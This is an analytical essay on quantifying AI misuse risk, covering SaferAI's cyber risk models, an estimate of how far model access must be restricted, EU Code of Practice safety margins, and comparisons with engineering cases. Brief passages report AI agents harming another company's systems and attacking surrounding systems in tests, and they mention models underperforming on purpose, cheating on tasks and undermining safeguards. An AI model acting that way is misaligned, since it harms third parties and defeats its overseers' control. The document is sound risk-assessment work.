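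Widening access gradually is a sensible way to learn about common kinds of misuse, but it reveals little about rare disasters. If wide access led to one catastrophic attack every ten years on average, the first month would still have a 99% chance of passing without one. Even at one attack a year, the chance would be 92%. By 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI had already built a line of always-on agents on Astra.

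A model's capability level is also weak evidence of what it will do without a malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing harmed another company's systems, which their capability level did not predict. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

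## Models that put numbers on AI-assisted cyber attacks

A company deciding who may use a model like Astra needs to know how much damage each choice would cause or prevent, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. Two groups of researchers have tried to calculate this damage for cyber attacks. SaferAI, a research organisation, published a general method in December 2025 and applied it to nine kinds of attack. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used a simpler calculation to estimate how tightly a company would have to restrict a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They concluded that attackers' exposure to the model would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

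### From benchmark scores to damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the six steps of the SaferAI method in detail. Analysts first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyber attacks there are 560 combinations, so the analysts keep those that are plausible, common in the past, and likely to become easier with AI.

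They then split each scenario into factors:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is the formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI might attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, analysts divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiply the chances of completing each step given that the earlier ones worked. In one ransomware profile, for example, the attackers have a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running their software there, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of spreading to other machines, 90% of collecting the data, 85% of getting it out, and 80% of doing the final damage, which gives an 8.4% chance of success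 overall. If AI raised the chance of running the software from 50% to 75%, the total would rise to 12.5%, while raising the chance of collecting the data from 90% to 100% would increase the total only to 9.3%.

In the third step, the analysts take a baseline without AI from incident reports, police data and security companies, and specialists review it. To test the review, the SaferAI team planted false values for three of the 12 probabilities in one baseline, and the reviewer objected to all three.

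Next, the analysts choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate what an AI model can do. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that researchers reported for a reward.

No data connect a benchmark score to success in a real attack, so the fifth step is to ask experts. An expert might be told to imagine an AI model that reliably solves one particular puzzle and any easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. The expert then estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to this model could write the malware the group needs. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The group of experts then discusses the answers,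 and everyone estimates again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) was a first trial of this step. It linked Cybench scores to a single factor and suggested that the result could give "indicative probability estimates" for future models. It also recommended trying more participants and longer discussions.

The last step combines the answers. The analysts turn each one into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution that runs from a to b with a most likely value m, and has the mean

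mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks 100 groups are most likely but anything from 50 to 600 is possible, the mean is 175, well above the best guess because of the long upper tail.

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to do more damage. Combining one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage would let their differences cancel, and the final range would understate their disagreement.

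### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The panel could cover only one scenario, in which about ten criminals with $1 million break into a company of 75 to 250 employees, steal its data and encrypt its files. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, give a range and a written reason for each, and revise them after the discussion.

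The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement still makes risk harder to estimate, because capability tests provide no evidence about these quantities.

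Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that an expert judged their own uncertainty poorly, although the whole group could have been far from the truth.

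When the researchers combined the answers, the mean increase in damage was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results. A few very high estimates therefore determined much of the expected harm, as the heavy tail did for the weapons laboratories' gates. The true tail may be heavier still, because the experts were describing their uncertainty about average damage. Murray and colleagues warn that such estimates are a poor way to capture rare attacks that do far more damage than average, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

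### Simulated experts for the other eight scenarios

A panel for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded in the formula, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less, possibly because five characters played by the same AI model are less diverse than five people. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more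 capable model than from a less capable one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a framework for evaluating simulated panels, cites earlier work in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ones.

For the best AI models of late 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, the estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where AI can already write convincing messages and research victims. The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies.

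Giving spies a better tool is unlikely to make them less dangerous. The simulated experts did argue that current AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues found a second cause of the lower risk estimates. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the example above, the baseline has a most likely value of 100 and a range from 50 to 600. If a simulated expert who believes that AI makes an attack more dangerous raises the most likely value to 120 but gives a range of 80 to 160, the mean in the risk model still falls by almost a third, from 175 to 120.

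The main change was in the number of attackers in some scenarios, and in the chance of success or the damage in others. It was never in the number of attempts per attacker, because the simulated experts thought that policing and a shortage of equipment would limit how often a group could attack. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into the network, running malicious software and causing the final damage, but this varied widely between scenarios.

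Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not respond. The benchmarks also became outdated quickly. The study treated an AI model that solves all of Cybench as a hypothetical future case, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best score had reached about 93%. AI models had almost reached the top of the scale, as they had with METR's time horizons.

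### Where the 1.5% comes from

Anterola and colleagues define added harm as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over every type of attack. They then multiply this by a factor for the type of access. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For vetted customers, it is between 0.001 and 0.09, depending on how well attackers can pose as legitimate users.

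They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report.) They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and assume that AI brings additional attempts of each type. If v is the number of extra attempts as a share of the existing number N, q is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success, then

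Added harm = v × N × q × h

For phishing, 20% more attempts on top of 80 million, with a 12% chance of success and $10,000 of harm each time, gives $19.2 billion. The full calculation for an AI model at the level of Mythos Preview is:

| Type of attack | Existing attempts a year | Extra attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
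| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large organisations | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large organisations | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | about 3,300 | 2 to 5% | 0.1 to 1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
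| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

They take their limit of $1 billion from California's SB-53, a law that requires AI developers to manage catastrophic risks. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so a company would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that public access creates.

Few of the numbers in the table are measurements. The 60% comes from AISI's cyber range, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues describe the other inputs as their own priors, or starting assumptions, which they set without an expert panel. They also chose the values for existing attempts, success rates and harms so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. That total includes what companies spend on security, so the calculation counts some spending on defenses such as firewalls as harm from successful attacks.

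### Changing the inputs

The two inputs that matter most are the baseline and the number of extra attempts. The share of public exposure that would keep added harm at $1 billion changes with them as follows:

| Baseline harm a year | Half the extra attempts | As assumed | Twice the extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 14.7% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| $500 billion | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| $1 trillion | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

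The permitted exposure varies 40-fold across the table, even though the baseline stays within its published interval and the number of extra attempts changes by at most a factor of two. A company whose safeguards let through 5% of public exposure would pass only in the first row, and would fail even there if AI led to twice the assumed number of extra attempts.

By contrast, the result from the cyber range has little effect on the estimate. If the AI model had never completed the range and added nothing to attacks on large organisations, the added harm would still be $49.9 billion and the permitted exposure 2.0%. About 73% of the total comes from the first four rows, which are mostly high-volume crime that requires little skill. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the 60% figure a second way, by multiplying the steps of the ransomware profile described earlier, and get 8.4%, about a seventh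 as much. They do not resolve the conflict. Using the lower figure would reduce the added harm to $52.4 billion and raise the permitted exposure to 1.9%.

The table counts only the extra attempts, which assumes that criminals who were already attacking gain nothing from AI. This assumption is less visible but has a larger effect. If those criminals also used AI and reached the success rates in the first six rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion and the permitted exposure would be 0.6%.

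The calculation leaves out the benefits to defenders, which would reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues test their effect by assuming that defensive AI cancels up to 75% of the harm that AI adds in the first four rows, which still leaves $30.7 billion. But better defences would also stop attacks that involve no AI. If the same technology prevented 14% of the existing $500 billion in harm, that would offset the entire $67.9 billion. A company that restricts access to its AI model may delay some of this benefit, so a calculation that counts only attacks is biased towards restriction.

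Anterola and colleagues' strongest claim is that the damage from public access would exceed $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. Within the calculation, this is quite robust. With the central baseline, the number of extra attempts would have to be 68 times smaller to bring the total down to $1 billion, so phishing would grow by 0.3% instead of 20%. Even with the lowest baseline, the total would reach $1 billion if phishing grew by about 1.5% and the other types of attack grew in proportion. It is easy to believe that a highly capable AI model would add that much crime, but the calculation can't show whether it would add more than it prevents.

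### A yearly total and a single disaster

The comparison with the law is also flawed because the $1 billion in SB-53 refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as a rough reference, but the difference is large. The phishing row consists of about 1.9 million additional successful attacks at $10,000 each, which would not be a catastrophe in the legal sense however many there were.

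Their table can be used to estimate the risk of a single disaster instead. Only two types of attack cause more than $1 billion in harm on average: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and strategic compromise on a national scale ($10 billion). There are 60 attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure, each with a 0.2% chance of success, so 2% more attempts would add 0.0024 successes a year. Strategic compromises would add another 0.00024. Together, these amount to about one extra disaster every 380 years, with an expected cost of roughly $10 million a year.

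Under the same assumptions, AI is therefore 68 times over the limit on one reading, while on the other an additional billion-dollar attack is very unlikely. Both readings are valid, but they call for different policies. A government worried about the yearly total would focus on phishing and email fraud, and one worried about disasters on power grids and widely used software.

The second reading is also far more fragile. The table includes 0.35 extra successes a year in attacks through software suppliers, with an average harm of $500 million per attack. If one in ten of these caused more than $1 billion of damage, they would add a disaster every 29 years, and the one-in-380-years figure would be badly wrong. Kaplan and Garrick's curve of damage against probability would show how often attacks cause that much damage, which an average cannot show.

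### A trigger that does not need the dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues propose the first full completion of AISI's cyber range as a common trigger, which is much simpler than their calculation. Testers would have to fix the token budget and the number of attempts in advance. This trigger is the lowest of several levels, and later ones cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended networks without help.

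Their protection against a lucky run, an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval whose lower end must be above zero, fails however many attempts there are. After one success in n attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is above zero for every n. It is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.025% for a hundred. The reason is simple: an AI model with no chance of completing the attack would never complete it, so a single success already proves that the chance is not zero.

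The chance of setting off the trigger therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. An AI model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would set it off 10% of the time in ten attempts, 40% in fifty and 63% in a hundred. Fixing the number beforehand stops a company from choosing it to suit the result, but somebody still has to decide what it should be.

A rule that guarded against luck would need a higher bar and would miss more dangerous models. If the lower end of the interval had to be above 5%, an AI model would need three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview's first result would have met that standard, but GPT-5.5's two in ten would not. This stricter rule would miss a model with a true success rate of 20% about two-thirds of the time. Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so I think triggering on one success is the better choice, but defenders of that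 rule should not claim that it filters out lucky runs.

Anterola and colleagues say that their trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it depends on the change from no completions to some. Objections to the $500 billion, the extra attempts and the access factors therefore don't affect the trigger. But this also means that the expected-harm calculation did not select the trigger, although they present expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse. They propose a capability threshold, like OpenAI's High but easier for outsiders to check.

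The two parts of the paper imply different thresholds for safeguards. By its dollar estimates, an AI model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the reference value, if it helps with phishing and fraud as much as Mythos Preview does. Completing the attack in two of ten attempts adds another $6 billion, and completing it in six adds $18 billion. If $1 billion were the limit, safeguards would have been due well before any model completed the attack. Waiting until then is justified only if breaking into whole networks is a different and more serious kind of danger than a large volume of fraud. That may be true, but a dollar total across all types of attack does not capture the difference.

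The concession covers only when safeguards start. How strong they must be still depends on the 1.5% figure, and therefore on all the assumptions behind it. A company that set off the trigger would know it had to do more, but its target could be anywhere between 0.4% and 15%, depending on two uncertain inputs.

### Which measurement would change the answer

The best defence of these risk models is that critics can find and replace the assumptions they disagree with. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with its uplift limits of 2.8 and 5, but anyone can with the table of cyber attacks. The table's baseline, for example, implies that even without AI the world suffers six infrastructure disruptions a year costing $3 billion each, and about one national compromise a year costing $10 billion. Attacks that large are hard to hide, so incident records could support or refute those figures fairly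 quickly.

Numerical forecasts can also be tested against data, unlike a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly estimates then show no effect, analysts have strong evidence that something in the model is wrong.

The calculations are also useful for deciding what to measure next. More attempts on the cyber range would add little for this purpose, since going from no completions to six in ten lowers the permitted exposure only from 2.0% to 1.5%. Records of how much phishing and fraud increase after a new AI model is released would be far more useful.

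For a company choosing whether to offer access to vetted customers, the most valuable measurement is how far vetting reduces organised criminals' access to the model. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm from offering vetted access at $0.32 billion a year, below the $1 billion reference. Half of that harm comes from organised criminals attacking large organisations, and the estimate for that half rests on a guess that vetting cuts these criminals' access to 0.9% of the level under public access. If the true figure were 4.7%, the total would reach $1 billion and no longer be below the reference. An auditor could begin to test the guess by having investigators pose as customers and counting how often they are granted access, how often monitoring then misses them, and how easily they can take over a genuine customer's account.

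## The European Union's requirement for a safety margin

The European Union asks AI developers for both a probability estimate and a safety margin for the same risk. Its AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the models' advanced abilities. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can show that it has done this. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not specify how large the margin should be.

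### Estimates and tiers

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision makers. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity.

The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Samwald and colleagues give three examples. The simplest is a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". The next is a pair of ratings, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The third gives a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. A regulator could use only the third to calculate expected harm.

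Verbal ratings can hide large changes in risk. A company could fairly call an engineered epidemic "unlikely" at both of Righetti's estimates, 0.15% and 1.0% a year, so its rating would stay the same while the risk rose almost sevenfold. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. They also find that companies lack specific guidance on how to present estimates that are useful for decisions but still show the uncertainty.

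To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company must set measurable "systemic risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, so they are essentially capability thresholds, although it may add other measures, including risk estimates. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four named ones, the company can use other criteria.

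The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it may develop, release or use the model only if it judges that they do. A numerical estimate would be most useful here, because it could show why a tier belongs at one level of ability and not at a higher one. But the company may estimate risk in words instead of numbers, and it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. By contrast, according to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

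### What the margin must cover

The margin has to allow for a model becoming more dangerous after its assessment. Users may connect it to better tools or give it more computing power, and the developer may train it further. Companies must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so a margin should last at least that long. They must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

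The assessment may also be wrong. Samwald and colleagues give the example of under-elicitation, and require testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the company's scenarios. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. A company that cannot find qualified outside evaluators must treat their absence as additional uncertainty.

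Their other example is the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, much as Eardley and colleagues proposed counting how often experts on nuclear weapons had been wrong. A comparable record for AI would include AISI's cyber range, where a run of failures by AI models ended abruptly in April 2026. A company that had treated those failures as proof of a wide margin would now have a reason to require more margin in future assessments.

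Finally, the margin must allow for safeguards that attackers get around or switch off, or that the model undermines. This matters little while a model is too weak to cause the harm. Once it has passed a tier, as Claude Opus 4 may have done, safety depends mainly on the safeguards, and the company needs a margin in how well they work. Suppose the company decides that at most 1% of attempts to get around them may succeed. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 independent attempts, none successful, to show this, and about 900 to show that the rate is at most a third of the limit.

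### How large a margin should be

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which gives a company little help in choosing a number. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, set a fixed factor of 1.67 for new reactor designs.

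A few months before the final Code, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) made more specific proposals in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended setting limits well below the level of a human expert, for instance halfway to it, especially for models whose weights anyone will be able to download. A company cannot monitor or withdraw such a model once it is public, and users can train away its safeguards. For the same reason, they wanted some limits to apply regardless of a model's safeguards.

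The halfway point is an example, not a calculated value, and its effect depends on the scale. On the virology test described earlier, half the experts' average would be 11%, and Claude Opus 4 scored three times that. On METR's time-horizon scale, models would reach half the limit only three to seven months before the full limit.

Raman and colleagues also write that, when measurements are uncertain, a developer can check whether the average uplift is below the limit or, more strictly, whether the top of its confidence interval is below it. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend testing a larger sample. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 would have passed the first check but failed the second.

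More testing makes sense when the margin is real but the sample is small, though it becomes less practical as the result gets closer to the limit. If Opus 4's uplift had been 2.7 instead of 2.53, Anthropic would have needed more than 900 people per group, instead of about 120, to bring the top of the interval down to 2.8. A larger sample also reduces only random error. It cannot correct for weak prompts or a model that underperforms on purpose, and it cannot show how much the model will improve later.

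A company could instead work out the margin from the uncertainties that the Code lists. Take the illustrative limit of a 40-hour time horizon used earlier for METR's argument, and suppose that better tools could double a model's horizon after release. The measured horizon must then be below 20 hours even if the measurement is perfect. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of METR's confidence interval was 2.2 times the main estimate. After METR corrected for faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the top was 6.4 times the main estimate. Dividing 20 hours by each factor gives very different results:

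| Allowance | Highest acceptable measured horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 40 hours |
| Halfway to the limit | 20 hours |
| Later improvement and sampling error | 9.3 hours |
| Later improvement, sampling error and scoring problems | 3.1 hours |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, passes in every row, though only narrowly in the last. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, passes under the halfway rule but fails under both stricter ones. A company could argue that any of the last three rows was an "appropriate" margin. I think the last row is the most defensible, because METR had found those scoring problems. The calculation assumes the 40-hour limit is correct, and an error in that limit could matter more than any of these allowances.

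### Comparing a model with an older one

The Code exempts a developer from some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must expect no materially different scenarios, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. The developer must also allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code again doesn't state how wide.

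A similar principle applies in European transport, where a new system must add no more risk than the best existing one. Under the Code, however, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risk unacceptable.

The developer may also disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The new model can itself become a reference once the developer has fully assessed it and reported it to the EU's AI Office. Small increases could therefore add up, as they could with METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this danger for shifting baselines in general. The full assessment is the main protection against it, and how well it works depends on the tiers and margins the developer has chosen.

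### What companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence of how far companies are from such a system. It scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

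On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, largely because they described specific ways a catastrophe could happen. No company published probabilities or severities for its scenarios. Scores for defining an acceptable level of risk were lower, with Meta highest at 22%. No company defined that level by combining a severity with a probability. xAI, for example, referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but gave no probability.

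Numerical capability thresholds were also rare. OpenAI set one of the few, which a model would reach by making AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Without such a target, outsiders cannot tell how much margin the safeguards leave.

These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they comply with the Code, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which also develops quantitative risk models, and their criteria reward numerical limits that many developers consider premature. A company with a sound argument based on a margin could therefore lose points for not giving a probability. But it would still need to show that its safeguards are strong enough for its models'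 abilities, and no company scored above 50% for showing this.

### Enforcement in Europe and California

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. These are seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, but must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

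The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the AI Office's power to enforce them began in August 2026 for new models and will begin in August 2027 for models already on the market.

Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report must describe the safety margin and the conditions under which the company's argument would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide these details on time. The Code does not require the Office to approve a model before release, whereas a reactor needs a licence to operate. The public may see only a summary, without commercially sensitive details, so outsiders might never learn how large a margin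 was.

If the AI Office challenges a margin, it will have to argue about what "appropriate" means. It could make this easier by asking every company to state its margin in the same form: the measured value, the tier, and a separate allowance for later improvement, errors in the assessment and failures of safeguards. The Office could then compare the companies' margins without agreeing with them on the probability of a catastrophe.

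California's SB-53, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk by deaths as well as by $1 billion of damage, and it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues write that developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

This can reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises that fewer than 1% of attacks on its safeguards will succeed, and the true figure turns out to be 2%. Another promises only "appropriate" safeguards, and 10% of attacks succeed. The first has clearly broken its framework, although its model is better protected. Developers can also remove a limit before it becomes binding. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok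 4, which xAI released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks.

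## When a margin is enough: the cases compared

A developer who releases a model because it falls well short of a dangerous ability, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, relies on five premises:

1. The catastrophe can happen only if the model has a particular ability.
2. The developer understands how much of that ability it takes, which is the limit.
3. The model falls short of the limit by more than the uncertainty in the measurement and the limit.
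4. The gap will last until the next test.
5. The decision is a yes or a no.

In the engineering cases, a physical quantity such as ground shaking or the erosion of an O-ring takes the place of the ability.

The developer knows what kind of decision it faces but could be wrong about any of the other four premises. If it is 90% sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it should be only 66% sure that all four are true.

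### How the premises fared

| Case | Harm requires crossing the limit | Limit understood | Gap exceeds uncertainty | Gap lasts | Yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake margins | Mostly, but generators also fail for other reasons | Yes | Yes at Millstone 3 | For decades, with maintenance | Yes at Millstone 3, no for ranking plants or repairs |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, if designers know every gate | Partly | Yes at most gates | Yes, with yearly checks | Yes for certification, no for ranking gates |
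| Challenger | No, a ring could also seal too late | No | No | No, conditions changed with each launch | Yes |
| METR and GPT-5 | Plausible for a tenfold research speed-up, not for a doubling | Only a minimum | Yes in 2025, no by early 2026 | About six months | Yes |
| Anthropic, biology | Partly, since harm rises gradually | Roughly | No for Claude Opus 4 | No reliable gap | Yes |
| OpenAI, cyber | Yes for the attacks it defines, no for ordinary crime | In words only | No for Astra | No | Yes for adding safeguards, no for choosing who gets access |
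| Cyber damage estimates | No, fraud takes little skill | No, the $1 billion limit came from another context | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The company decides | The company decides | Required, with no set size | Required for about six months | Yes |

The Millstone 3 decision came closest to satisfying all five premises, largely because the NRC had narrowed its question to whether one reactor could survive one particular earthquake.

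The claim that a catastrophe requires a certain ability is easiest to defend when harm starts abruptly, just as a spark ignites nothing until it reaches a minimum energy. But harm from fraud, or from help with biology, rises gradually as models improve. Setting a limit in those cases means deciding how much added harm to accept, as Anthropic did with its uplift limit of 2.8, and nobody can decide that sensibly without some estimate of the harm.

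Developers can understand a limit without knowing its exact value. METR judged only that a time horizon of 20 hours would be too low to be dangerous, and that was enough to assess GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. NASA's managers made a worse decision with a more precise limit. They had an exact figure for how much rubber an O-ring could lose and still seal, but they did not understand how the joint failed.

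Test results alone may be weak evidence of a capability margin. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to safety arguments that rely on developers finding nothing wrong with a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They would want an AI developer to show, for example, how it changed a model's training to limit dangerous knowledge. Such evidence would be most useful when testers suspect a model is hiding what it can do.

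The difficulty of the tests matters too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing both at the limit and within a certain distance of it, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it. If every task is far too easy or far too hard, a model can improve a great deal without its score changing.

Anthropic and OpenAI made defensible decisions without an adequate capability margin by treating doubt as a reason to add safeguards. A company can follow this policy without a probability estimate as long as the safeguards are ready and their drawbacks are small compared with the harm they might prevent. If the only available safeguard is to withhold a valuable model for years, the company has to ask how much risk the delay would avoid.

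### What a margin leaves out even when the premises hold

Margins cannot be added together to give a total risk. Suppose there are 50 models, each with four pathways to catastrophe, and each of the 200 combinations passes its test with a margin that leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 18%, which a regulator could not work out from the 200 passes alone.

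Risk estimates can be added if they share a unit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI developers have no such combined limit. Ziosi and colleagues find that safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable. Some industries accept an increase in one risk if they reduce another by at least as much. An AI developer could apply that rule to cyber and biological risks only by measuring both in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

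A capability margin also doesn't measure the effect of safeguards outside the model. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order and stopped half of all attempts to make a virus, the expected harm from those attempts would halve, but the model's scores on biology tests would stay the same. A developer could argue that the capability limit had risen, but would need an estimate of harm to work out by how much.

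A capability margin also offers no starting point for weighing risks against benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe a quantitative method, in which maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provided for each death it risked, then applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI, so the method would need changes.

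A test of ability also does not show how often a model will do harm that nobody requested, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe cannot cause one unprompted either, but it may still use its abilities in harmful ways.

### What would take the place of the hazard curve

Engineers can turn a seismic margin into a frequency because seismologists supply a curve showing how often strong shaking occurs. For deliberate misuse of AI, the equivalent curve would show how many people attempt an attack each year at each level of skill and resources. Evaluators could estimate how often people at each level would succeed with a model's help, then add up the results.

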